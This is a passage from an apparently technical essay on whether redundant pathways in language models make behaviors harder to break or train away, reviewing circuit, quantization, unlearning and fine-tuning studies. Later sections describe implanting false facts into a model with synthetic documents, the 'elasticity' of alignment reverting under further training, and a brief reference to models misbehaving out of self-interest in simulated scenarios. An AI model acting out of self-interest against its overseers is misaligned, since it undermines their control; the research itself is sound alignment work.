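Chhabra and colleagues also trained GPT-2 small to get the task wrong. In one set of sentences, they replaced the right name with the repeated one, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". Over five epochs, the average margin fell from 3.55 to −11.06. The name movers still copied a name, but it was now the repeated one, and the heads that had opposed the right name now opposed the repeated name.

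In another set, the sentence ended with a random name that hadn't appeared before. After three epochs the model gave many names almost the same score. On one prompt, Mary, the right answer, scored 21.70 and Elizabeth scored 21.40. The S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, were steering them away from both names in the prompt.

Retraining the corrupted models on correct sentences, for three epochs in one case and five in the other, restored the original mechanism. The retrained models' circuits resembled the original one, accounted for 95% and 96% of the models' performance, and were stronger than before the corruption. Similarly, on the year task, three epochs of training on earlier years reversed the model's preference and dropped most of the attention heads from the circuit, and three epochs on correct examples then brought heads back and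 restored the behavior.

The corruption may have changed only some steps of a pathway and left the rest usable, which would explain the quick return more simply than copies of the mechanism surviving somewhere. If the model can still detect which name is repeated, for example, retraining only has to correct what later heads do with that information. Even a behavior with a single pathway could then return quickly. Chhabra and colleagues didn't compare the recovery with how fast a model that had never had the circuit would learn it from the same sentences, so the speed of the return is weak evidence of how much survived.

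The corruption is more informative about the backup heads, which lost their function along with the name movers in the experiment with random names. Ablating the name movers doesn't change the backup heads' weights, but further training can change both groups at once.

### Heads that come and go during training

Fine-tuning starts from a trained model, so it can't show how a behavior's support first develops. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed Pythia models through their original training on 300 billion tokens, using 154 checkpoints. They searched for circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Besides IOI and the year task, they tested whether a model picks "he" or "she" to match a name and makes a verb agree with its subject.

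Once a model had learned a task, its performance mostly held steady or improved, but the heads that carried out the task changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main "successor head", which raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. It lost that role near the end of training, just as head 11.0 was gaining it.

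The overall method for IOI stayed the same through these changes. At each checkpoint tested, name movers and heads that push down repeated names produced more than 70% of the measured effect on the output. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may help keep performance stable while heads change roles, but they leave testing this to future work.

A component that replaces another during training isn't necessarily a backup for it. Suppose head A supplies 4 points at one checkpoint while head B supplies none, and at a later checkpoint B supplies 4 and A supplies none. The two heads together may never have supplied more than 4 points. Removing A at the first checkpoint, or B at the second, would break the behavior.

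A sudden switch between neighboring checkpoints doesn't settle the matter either, because training had plenty of time to build a replacement between them. For most of training, Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 updates apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, which is roughly as much text as most of the models needed to develop their first induction heads from scratch. A better test would be to ablate head 4.6 at the last checkpoint where it still worked as a name mover. If the model still chose the right name with no further training, other heads must already have been able to do the job.

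Circuit sizes give the hypothesis little support. Larger models had larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. But all but the smallest model ended with about the same performance, so larger circuits didn't go with better learning. During training, circuit size sometimes stayed level and sometimes fluctuated, without a clear trend.

The absence of a trend is also weak evidence against the hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of a model's performance. If one pathway is enough to reach 80%, the circuit doesn't need to include a second, so backup pathways could accumulate outside it without making it larger.

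Support for a behavior may even become more concentrated as training continues. Tigges and colleagues found that the total strength of successor behavior among the heads in the circuit eventually declined, while performance on the year task did not. They suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the task, each with a larger effect.

### Circuits across OLMo-2's checkpoints

Li and Subramani examined a much longer training run, using ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open language model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight came from the main stage of training, and two came after a short final stage in which the developers lowered the learning rate and used more carefully chosen text.

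The researchers found a separate circuit for each of 500 examples per task, then measured the share of each circuit made up of components that appeared in at least 95% of the others. This share, called reuse, was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. It fell mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, reuse was 19% to 26% for IOI and lower for the other tasks.

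Falling reuse means that different examples relied on different components. It doesn't show that the model gained more pathways for any one example, because each example could still depend on a single pathway and fail if that pathway were removed. The high early reuse values are also hard to interpret, because the model couldn't yet do most of the tasks.

Their second measure is closer to a test of redundancy. It compares the damage from ablating a task's circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of components of the same size and type:

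$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after random ablation} - \text{accuracy after circuit ablation}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}.$$

If a behavior gained backups outside its circuit, the circuit's necessity should fall. But Li and Subramani warn that they could not interpret necessity for most of the main stage, because accuracy on several tasks was close to chance. Shortly before the final stage, the model answered only 2% of addition problems correctly, so an ablation could barely lower its accuracy.

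IOI was the clearest case. For the largest circuits tested, necessity was between 50% and 70% from 9 billion tokens to the end of the main training stage, then fell to between 9% and 13% after the final stage. Taken alone, this suggests the behavior stopped depending on its old circuit because it had gained alternatives.

A drop in necessity could also come from the random control. Suppose the intact model gets everything right, ablating the circuit leaves 30% accuracy, and ablating random components leaves 90%. Necessity is then 60%. If random ablation later leaves only 40% while circuit ablation still leaves 30%, necessity drops to 10%, even though the model depends on the circuit as much as before. Li and Subramani caution that OLMo-2-1B has only 272 attention heads and neuron blocks in total, so ablating even a few at random can substantially reduce accuracy. On a multiple-choice task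 about colors, random ablation after the final training stage cut accuracy from 93–98% to 38–63%.

The circuit may also have shrunk. The researchers ablated only the components shared by at least 95% of the examples' circuits. Reuse for IOI had fallen to 7% after the final stage in the smaller circuits for which they report it. With fewer shared components to remove, the ablation would probably do less damage even if no backup existed. Reporting the accuracy after each kind of ablation and the number of components removed would help separate these explanations.

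### Do more heads of one kind mean more redundancy?

The number of heads with the same function seems like a more direct sign of redundancy than circuit size. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted retrieval heads, which find a piece of information in a long text and copy it into the answer. Bayram hid a random five-character code in a long passage from a book, asked the model for it, and classed a head as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on the code in more than a tenth of the samples.

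Across 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, the count stayed near 100 of the model's 1,024 heads until the model had trained on about 2 trillion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. Bayram describes the rise as abrupt but cautions that it comes from a single training run.

Whether the extra heads made recall more redundant depends on how much each one contributed. Suppose the model needs 10 points of support to produce the code. A hundred heads that supply 0.2 points each give it 20 points, so it can lose 50 of them. Four hundred heads that supply 0.05 points each give it the same total, so it can lose 200. Removing 87 heads from each model would make only the first fail, while removing 60% of the heads from each would make both fail. The model with more heads can therefore lose a larger number of them, but not a larger share.

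Some of the extra heads may not have contributed, because the count depends on where a head attends, and a head can attend to the code without passing it on. Bayram ablated retrieval heads only in the released models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing all 87 detected heads reduced recall from 100% to zero, while removing 87 random other heads had no effect, so the group had no adequate backup outside it. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 58 retrieval heads left recall at 58%, so other components could still support some of it.

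In another experiment, Bayram damaged different numbers of retrieval heads by setting an eighth of each head's dimensions to zero, choosing the ones that help the head track position over long distances. Doing this to the 30 strongest of 101 retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-14B reduced recall by about 5 percentage points. With 51 heads the loss was about 59 points, and with all 101 it was about 98. In Mistral-7B, damaging the first 30 of 97 heads made almost no difference, but damaging all 97 reduced recall by about 69 points.

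The model can tolerate damage to some of these heads. But recall counted as correct only if the model reproduced the whole code, so small additive losses could accumulate unnoticed until the answer failed. Measuring the change in the code's score for each group of heads would help show whether the other heads were compensating or the model had a large margin.

The rise in OLMo-2's retrieval-head count also needs explaining. The released model had only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in Bayram's other tests, about as many as the early checkpoints. Bayram notes that the count varies with text length and the threshold, but doesn't explain a gap this large. The released model had also gone through a later stage of training. One late checkpoint had just 112 retrieval heads, although the count was between 300 and 400 before and after it. Until someone explains these differences and repeats the ablations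 at the checkpoints, the increase is poor evidence that recall gained pathways.

### Shared information in the visual cortex

The macaque experiment mentioned earlier found a steady increase in redundancy with learning, though of a different kind. In *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, researchers recorded neurons in two monkeys over weeks while the animals learned to tell apart two orientations of a pattern. They estimated how much information the neurons carried together, then repeated the calculation after shuffling the trials to remove correlations between neurons. The difference measures how much information the neurons share. It began near zero and grew until about half of each neuron's information was redundant. The same neurons, recorded on the same day, showed no consistent increase when the monkeys only looked at the patterns,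 which suggests that the increase came from doing the task and not from a lasting change in the route from the eye. The researchers attribute it to signals that pass between neurons and back from areas involved in the decision. If so, many neurons may share information because they receive it from the same source, and losing that source could affect all of them. Showing causal redundancy would require silencing some of the neurons and testing whether others could still support the monkeys' choices.

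### Joint ablations at every checkpoint

*The Kinetics of Training* proposes that circuits spread into redundant copies after a model has acquired an ability, but these studies do not settle whether they do. Testing this would require repeating the joint ablations that revealed the backups in GPT-2 small throughout a model's training.

The experimenter would have to identify the main pathway again at each checkpoint. Otherwise, one component replacing another could look like growing redundancy. For example, ablating head 4.6 in the small Pythia model might damage IOI after 20 billion tokens of training but have no effect after 100 billion, only because another head had replaced it. The behavior could have had one pathway at both checkpoints.

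After identifying the main pathway, the experimenter could track the fraction of excess damage described earlier, which is about 0.48 for the name movers and their backups in the released GPT-2 small. Stronger contributions alone wouldn't raise this fraction, but the experimenter would still have to exclude heads that merely stop opposing the answer.

Comparing prompts with equal margins would be a useful second control, but it is harder to apply across training than within one model. Training raises most margins, so prompts with a margin of 3 may be among the easiest at an early checkpoint but unusually difficult at a late one. Following the same prompts throughout, and separately comparing groups with equal margins at each checkpoint, would show whether this selection affects the result.

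The hypothesis would gain the most support if backup kept increasing after accuracy leveled off, and if it increased more for well-learned behaviors than for weakly learned ones at the same checkpoint. Several training runs would be needed to tell whether the pattern is general or specific to one model.

A first version wouldn't take much compute. Chhabra and colleagues used about 61 hours of GPU time for all their experiments, and their fine-tuned models already cover a wide range of margins. Repeating the joint ablations at epochs 1, 3, 10 and 100, with the added components among the candidates, would show whether the fraction of excess damage rises above 0.48 or stays about the same while the margin quadruples.

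## Why do heavily trained models become easier to damage?

Several experiments have found that the longer a language model trains, the more its performance tends to drop when researchers add noise to its weights, round them to fewer digits or train the model on something new. This is the strongest apparent evidence against the hypothesis, because if training kept adding backup pathways, the most heavily trained models should be the hardest to damage. However, these experiments disturb a whole model at once and measure its average performance.

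### Noise, fine-tuning and rounding

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Afterward, it scored up to 3% lower on a test of following instructions and about 2% lower on general benchmarks, roughly level with a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

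The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate kept falling, so the later ones had a lower learning rate as well as more training. To remove that difference, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise to each weight. They scaled the noise to the spread of each layer's weights before training, so it was the same size for every training length.

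With the noise held fixed, the rise in perplexity it caused grew steadily with the number of training tokens. At first the models improved faster than their sensitivity to noise grew, so the noisy models' perplexity fell too. Later the extra damage outweighed the improvement, and their perplexity rose again. With more noise, this rise began earlier in training.

Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Choosing the best learning rate for each new task sometimes helped, but perplexity on the original kind of text eventually rose after fine-tuning on math problems, Python code and two classification tasks.

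Rounding does similar damage. Developers often store a trained model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, which is called quantization. For *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the weights. The resulting increase in loss, $\delta$, closely followed

$$\delta = C\,\frac{D^{a}}{N^{b}}\,e^{-P/c},$$

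where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $N$ is the number of parameters and $P$ is the number of bits per weight after rounding. The constants $C$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from fitting the formula to the results. With the fitted values of $a$ (0.51) and $b$ (0.34), doubling the training data multiplies the damage by 1.42, while doubling the parameters multiplies it by 0.79. The damage therefore grows roughly with the number of tokens per parameter.

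The formula also implies that, past some point, more training makes the rounded model worse. At 8 bits per weight, reaching that point would take an unrealistic amount of data. Kumar and colleagues estimate that the problem becomes noticeable at around 5 bits in models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter.

### The role of the learning rate

Some of this fragility comes from lowering the learning rate late in training, which developers usually do because it improves the finished model. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured rounding damage in open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage rose early in training, then stayed roughly level for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply once the learning rate began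 to fall.

They also trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate at different points between 12 and 100 billion tokens. Rounding caused about the same damage each time. When they repeated the experiment by Kumar and colleagues with the original schedule, in which the learning rate falls gradually over most of the run, damage again grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate followed by a short decay, damage grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and did not grow in a 160-million-parameter one.

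A longer run with a gradual schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so the original experiments can't fully separate the two causes. Kumar and colleagues tried a different schedule, but it also lowered the rate over nearly the whole run.

Fine-tuning damage also seems to depend on the learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that SmolLM3 began to lose much more from fine-tuning just as its learning rate fell, though they acknowledge their evidence is correlational. An experiment by Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gives better evidence of a causal link. Models with 1 and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had never been lowered, even though lowering it could improve their performance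 before fine-tuning. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that long pretraining did less harm to OLMo-1B when the switch to the fine-tuning data was gradual, or when some of the old data stayed in the mix.

The amount of training may still matter by itself. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 60-million-parameter models on up to 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 tokens per parameter. Even with a constant learning rate and a short decay, the models trained longest were the most sensitive to rounding. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' 160-million-parameter model was trained on only about 625 tokens per parameter, which may be why its damage didn't grow.

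Long training doesn't have to make a model this fragile, though. Watts and colleagues also used a training method designed to find weights that can change slightly with little harm. After 192 billion tokens of training, fine-tuning on code raised an ordinary model's loss on the original kind of text by about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for a model trained with the other method. The advantage remained among models that had performed equally well before fine-tuning, so two models can predict text equally well and still differ greatly in how much fine-tuning damages them.

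### Sharpness, shared features and limited capacity

These results fit an explanation based on sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the trained weights. For a small change to the weights,

$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{distance}^2 \times \text{curvature},$$

where distance is how far the weights move and curvature is measured in the direction they move. Cutting the learning rate $\eta$ to a tenth raises the sharpness limit of $2/\eta$ tenfold, so the model can settle somewhere much sharper.

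Sharpness is probably not the whole explanation, because the formula that predicts damage from sharpness is unreliable for large changes. Springer and colleagues found much more damage than the formula predicts, while Watts and colleagues usually found less.

Kumar and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, which they call speculative. A model may build later features out of earlier ones. If an early feature first supports one behavior and later supports ten, the same damage to it will then harm ten behaviors, even if the original behavior has become no more fragile.

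A third proposal is that a model has a fixed number of parameters to divide among everything it learns, so the more behaviors it learns, the less spare capacity each one has. This fits the finding that the same amount of training harms larger models less. It could also explain why Springer and colleagues saw no effect at 7 billion parameters. OLMo-1B began to get worse after about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger model had been trained on only about 430. But limited capacity can't explain why models of the same size, trained on the same amount of data, differ so much depending on the training method.

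Of these explanations, limited capacity would count most strongly against the hypothesis. If training reuses the backup weights of old behaviors for new ones, common behaviors could lose pathways as training continues.

### Noise doesn't test for a spare pathway

Noise and rounding disturb every pathway at once, so they can miss a difference that ablation would reveal.

In the earlier model with two identical inputs, the model still gives the right answer after losing the first input if the weights are 1 and 1, but not if they are 2 and 0. But adding random noise to both weights disturbs the right answer's lead by the same amount in either case, because the lead is the sum of the weights. With three weights in each pathway, splitting the strength evenly between the pathways reduces the damage from small amounts of noise, but only by about a fifth.

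A model can therefore become more sensitive to noise without losing any backups, and could even gain some. But the experiments do count against the broader claim that more training makes a model more robust to every kind of damage.

### Averages can hide sturdier behaviors

Average damage can also rise while common behaviors become harder to break. Suppose half of all text depends on one common behavior and the other half on many rare ones. At an early checkpoint, the model has learned only the common behavior, and a disturbance breaks its single pathway 30% of the time. By a later checkpoint, the common behavior has a second pathway that fails independently at the same rate, so the disturbance breaks both only 9% of the time. The model has also learned the rare behaviors, but each has only one pathway, which breaks 60% of the time. Every failure adds 1 point to the loss on the text that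 needs the behavior.

| Behavior | Share of text | Average damage, early | Average damage, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 50% | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Rare | 50% | 0 (not yet learned) | 0.30 |
| All text | 100% | 0.15 | 0.345 |

Average damage more than doubles, even though damage to the common behavior falls by 70%. This result depends on the rare behaviors together covering a large share of the text. If they covered 10%, average damage would fall.

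This example explains why damage might grow, but not the U-shaped curve, where the disturbed model ends up worse than it would have been with less training. Suppose learning the rare behaviors had lowered the loss by 1 point on the text that needs them. Before learning them, the disturbed model's loss was 0.65 points above the best possible, with 0.15 from damage and 0.5 from what it hadn't learned. Afterward, it is only 0.345 points above. The example would produce the U-shaped curve only if breaking a behavior raised the loss by more than learning it had lowered it. If each failure of a rare behavior raised the loss by 3 points, the later model would be 0.945 points above the best possible. That could happen if a model that hasn't learned a fact spreads its guesses over many answers, while a damaged one confidently gives a wrong answer.

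Springer and colleagues' theory has this property. They analyze a two-layer linear network that learns its features one at a time, starting with the strongest. If the network has $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs, and the noise in each weight has variance $v$, learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$ but adds $2dv\sigma$ to the damage from noise. With $d = 10$ and $v = 0.01$, a feature of strength 1 lowers the loss by 1 and adds 0.2 to the damage. A feature of strength 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.01 and adds 0.02 to the damage, so learning it raises the noisy network's loss.

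The formula assigns 0.011 of that 0.02 to the input that carries the new feature and 0.001 to each of the other nine. Most of the added damage therefore falls on the new feature, and the older features are damaged slightly more than before. No feature gains or loses a pathway, so the U-shaped curve can appear without any change in redundancy.

### Which behaviors become fragile?

Researchers would have to measure damage separately for different behaviors to find out whether a model's best-learned behaviors become more fragile. They could add the same noise to a series of checkpoints and group the test prompts by how common each behavior is in the training data and how early the model learned it. They should measure the change in the right answer's score as well as the number of wrong answers, because if the right answer's lead over the alternatives grows during training, damage could increase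 without producing more wrong answers.

The checkpoints should also have the same learning rate or come after the same kind of decay, because a falling learning rate could otherwise look like a change in redundancy. This may already have affected the circuit results for OLMo-2-1B, where ablating random components did a great deal of damage after the final stage of training. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that rounding damage rose sharply in the OLMo-2 models during that same stage. Checkpoints from SmolLM3's long stretch at a constant learning rate would make a better test, and adding noise to them requires no further training.

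The results on heavily trained models would be compatible with the hypothesis if damage to early, common behaviors stayed level or fell while total damage rose. If those behaviors instead became fragile as quickly as rare, recently learned ones, the argument from averages would fail. Greater sharpness could still explain the fragility, since noise affects the main pathway and its backup together. Joint ablations on the same groups of prompts would then show whether the common behaviors had lost their backups.

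## Are redundant behaviors harder to train away?

A disposition is a tendency, such as honesty or flattery, that affects a model's answers to many kinds of prompt. It is entrenched if it persists when developers train the model further. If redundant dispositions were usually entrenched, developers could use ablation to find which ones would be hard to remove. The argument is that many pathways are a sign of deep training, and deep training makes a disposition hard to remove.

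We can't safely infer from redundancy that a behavior was heavily trained, or from heavy training that it will be hard to train away. Dropout, weight decay and depth all affect how many pathways a network builds, so a redundant behavior may have had little training. Heavily trained models also often lose more on average from fine-tuning than lightly trained ones.

Researchers also need to measure entrenchment separately. They can train a model against a disposition and count how many examples it takes to reduce it to a chosen level. They can also train the model on unrelated data and measure how much the disposition weakens. But a disposition that no longer appears in a model's answers may be easy to restore, so they should compare how much training it takes to bring it back with how much it takes to teach it to a model that never had it.

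### Cutting pathways and training against them

Ablation removes a few components and leaves the rest unchanged, whereas a training step changes all the weights, so it can weaken every pathway at once.

In the earlier model with two identical inputs, splitting the strength evenly between two pathways protects the preferred answer against ablation, but much less against training toward the other answer. Each training step at first lowers the preferred answer's lead by $\eta g$ times the sharpness given earlier, where $g$ is now the size of the gradient toward the other answer. With one or two weights per pathway, splitting the strength doesn't change the sharpness, so the second pathway adds no protection. With three weights, the split version takes about 26% more steps to weaken by the same amount.

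Silent backups could make more of a difference. In the earlier formula, the main pathway $q$ and its backup $b$ both affect the score through a shared step, $w$. While both are working, slightly weakening either one leaves the score unchanged. Gradient descent therefore changes neither and lowers the score through $w$, or through the part of the score that uses neither pathway. Removal is slower than with a single pathway, where training would weaken $q$ as well as $w$. Both pathways also still work afterward, so the behavior would return as soon as $w$ recovered. Real backups compensate only partly, so training would probably weaken them somewhat.

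### Thin changes over intact abilities

Fine-tuning can suppress an ability without removing it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in random strings. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter *a* and 0.1% were about *b*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one.

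Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning quickly reduced the model's accuracy at counting *a*. But when they used a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons afterward revived this ability and made the model worse at counting *b*. They call a small, local change like the one fine-tuning made here a "wrapper". A larger learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation too.

They also trained models on simple children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop writing plot twists. One method left twists in 12% of stories. When that model was then trained on stories with twists, the share rose to 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A model that had never seen twists in its original training also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300, so the first model must have kept something useful for writing twists. The fine-tuned IOI models also recovered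 quickly after corruption, but that experiment had no such comparison.

These results fit the idea that a thin, recently learned change is fragile. They are much weaker evidence that the older ability survived because it was redundant. An ability that relied on a single pathway would survive just as well if fine-tuning changed only a later step. Jain and colleagues also didn't compare joint and single ablations of the older ability.

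### Are frequent facts harder to remove?

There is good evidence that facts a model sees more often in training are harder to remove. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained GPT-2 models with 20 to 210 million parameters on invented biographies, repeating one group ten times as often as the others. By the end of training, the models answered questions about both groups almost equally well. The researchers then used unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge.

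Training the smallest model to unlearn where people worked reduced its accuracy on those questions to well below 20% for both frequent and less frequent biographies. But when given the start of a biography, the model still completed the frequent ones about 20 percentage points more accurately. Krishnan and colleagues also found that frequent facts were harder to unlearn in OLMo-7B, which they tested on real facts such as the capitals of countries.

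The invented biographies also show how a removal test can mislead. When the researchers taught the model to answer "I don't know", its accuracy at completing biographies never fell below 98% for either group. The training changed how the model answered questions but removed almost none of the underlying facts.

The two groups had similar accuracy before unlearning, but the frequent facts could still have had larger margins. In the single-layer model with two inputs, training away a margin of 8 points takes about 3.1 times as many steps as training away a margin of 2, even though the number of pathways is the same. More exposure could therefore make a fact harder to remove just by raising its margin.

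Model editing, which changes weights to replace a specific fact, gives similar results. *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (2024) reports that popular facts are easier for models to recall, and that edits to them more often fail when the question is reworded. But ordinary training can erase even very frequent facts. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model forgot 5.2% of the facts in a group that had appeared at least 1,000 times. In the Pythia models, updates on other text tended to overwrite frequent memorized sequences more than rare ones.

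The closest thing to direct evidence on structure comes from Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*. They used questions about fictional authors and ran unlearning five times to find answers that it consistently erased or consistently failed to erase. They extracted a reference circuit for each of these two groups from the model before unlearning. They then predicted how hard other answers would be to unlearn by comparing those answers' circuits with the two references.

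As predicted, unlearning was more successful on answers rated easy to unlearn, with an average score across four methods of 61.1, compared with 57.8 for the standard set and 43.7 for answers rated hard. The easy answers relied on a small set of connections that many of them shared, mostly in early and middle layers. The hard ones used a more varied set, with more connections close to the output. Cheng and colleagues interpret the hard answers' pattern as a sign of redundant, entangled representations that unlearning can't erase by changing a few connections.

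But as with the reuse scores for OLMo-2, variety among circuits doesn't imply that any one answer has a backup pathway. If 100 answers each depend on a different connection, unlearning has to change 100 connections, even though each answer has only one pathway. Cheng and colleagues also describe the pathways for hard-to-unlearn answers as longer, and a longer one is easier to break by ablation.

*A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler predictor, which adds random noise to the weights and rates an example as harder to unlearn if its probability changes less. Cheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.27 between this score and theirs, so the two can't both be accurate guides to difficulty. The noise score may partly reflect margin, because an answer with a large lead over the alternatives has a probability close to 1, which changes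 little when noise shifts the lead slightly.

A better test would look for backups of individual facts before unlearning them. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) describes a suitable method, which suppresses a fact's neurons one at a time, keeps those that have little effect on their own, and then searches among them for neurons that do matter when suppressed together. A follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024), reports groups of neurons that can each express the same fact independently. Applying this method to the frequent and rare biographies would show whether the facts that resisted unlearning had more backups or had only appeared more often in training.

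### How deeply can a model hold an implanted fact?

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) measured what they call belief depth. A model holds a fact deeply if it applies the fact in related tasks, sticks to it when challenged, and represents it internally the way it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model. Their most successful method was fine-tuning the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated the fact as true.

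One of the implanted facts was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The fine-tuned models used facts like this when writing code or estimating costs, and usually defended them through four rounds of debate. The models mostly kept to these facts even when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, were less stable. AlphaEdit, a method that writes facts directly into the weights, performed poorly throughout.

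Belief depth is a kind of persistence, but it differs from entrenchment, which is resistance to further training. Debating a model doesn't change its weights, so a belief that holds up in debate might still be trained away.

Two of the experiments are still useful for studying entrenchment. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of training documents from 500 to 40,000 and found that belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000, though implausible facts needed more. They also restricted fine-tuning to rank-1 updates, the simplest kind, in which two lists of numbers determine the change to a whole weight matrix. These updates worked much worse than the usual rank-64 ones after one pass through the documents, but implanted the facts strongly after ten. A deep belief can therefore come from a very compact change. The belief may still have more than one pathway, because the model also uses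 all its other weights to express it.

How researchers implant a fact affects how well it survives further training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that fine-tuning erased more of the edits made with AlphaEdit than of those made with MEMIT, another editing method. Fine-tuning also tended to erase a larger share of edits when the model contained more of them. But there were exceptions, such as when fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the success rate of 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL by 3.37 percentage points.

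*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) tracks edited facts separately from facts the model already knew. It removes anything related to the edits from the fine-tuning data, so any loss is a side effect rather than the result of training on a contradictory answer. A study of dispositions would need the same precaution.

### Which dispositions survive unrelated training?

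Developers usually train dispositions such as honesty after pretraining, on far less data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further fine-tuning therefore tends to return a model to its pretraining behavior. They call this "elasticity". In their theory, when new data disturbs a model, its fit to each older dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size:

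$$\text{size of dataset} \times \text{change in fit} \approx \text{constant}.$$

If the pretraining data were 1,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the disturbance would harm the fit to the fine-tuning data about 1,000 times as much.

Experiments by Ji and colleagues supported the general pattern. Further training quickly undid fine-tuned behavior, then had much less effect once the model was close to its pretraining behavior. This tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. Models with more alignment training also returned to their pretraining behavior faster when trained in the opposite direction. Extra fine-tuning therefore may not entrench a disposition, even if it makes it stronger at first.

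The theory is about amounts of data and doesn't involve pathways. It also treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, so it can't show whether the order of training matters.

The order of training seems to affect how well a behavior survives later fine-tuning. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, mixed different amounts of text about music into the pretraining data of a 135-million-parameter model. They then trained each version on music text until it stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on chemistry text. Before the chemistry training, all the versions predicted music text about equally well. Afterward, the versions that had seen more music text during pretraining predicted it better.

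The early-exposure versions had also seen more music text in total. In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues gave every version one pass through the same music text and varied only how much of it came during pretraining. Moving more of it to pretraining made the model worse at predicting music text before the chemistry training but better afterward. Models that perform equally well can therefore forget different amounts, and the difference doesn't have to come from total exposure.

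Feng and colleagues found that using dropout during the music training also helped the model retain what it had learned. The redundancy argument would predict this, since dropout favors redundancy. But they didn't count pathways, and dropout can affect training in other ways.

They attribute the benefit of early exposure to isolation. In their simplified linear network, early exposure builds features that the music text uses but the later training data never activates, so the gradient for those features is zero during later training. In such a network, a disposition with one isolated pathway could survive any amount of unrelated training, while one with ten pathways could disappear if the new task changed all ten. Isolation wouldn't protect a disposition against training aimed at it, because those examples would activate its pathway.

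de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, ran a similar test on something closer to a disposition. They used two published versions of Qwen3-32B that developers had trained to answer from a philosophy of impermanence, which made the model less likely to misbehave out of self-interest in simulated scenarios. Developers had fine-tuned one version only on example answers. They had first trained the other on synthetic documents, in a stage known as midtraining.

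de la Fuente and Conmy then trained both versions on ordinary questions with answers written by Qwen itself. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement in its behavior, compared with 39% for the midtrained one. These figures come from one run per version, and midtraining added exposure as well as changing its timing. In another comparison, dispositions trained with compact updates survived about as well as those trained by changing all the weights, though the authors call that result only suggestive.

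### Broad misbehavior and compact representations

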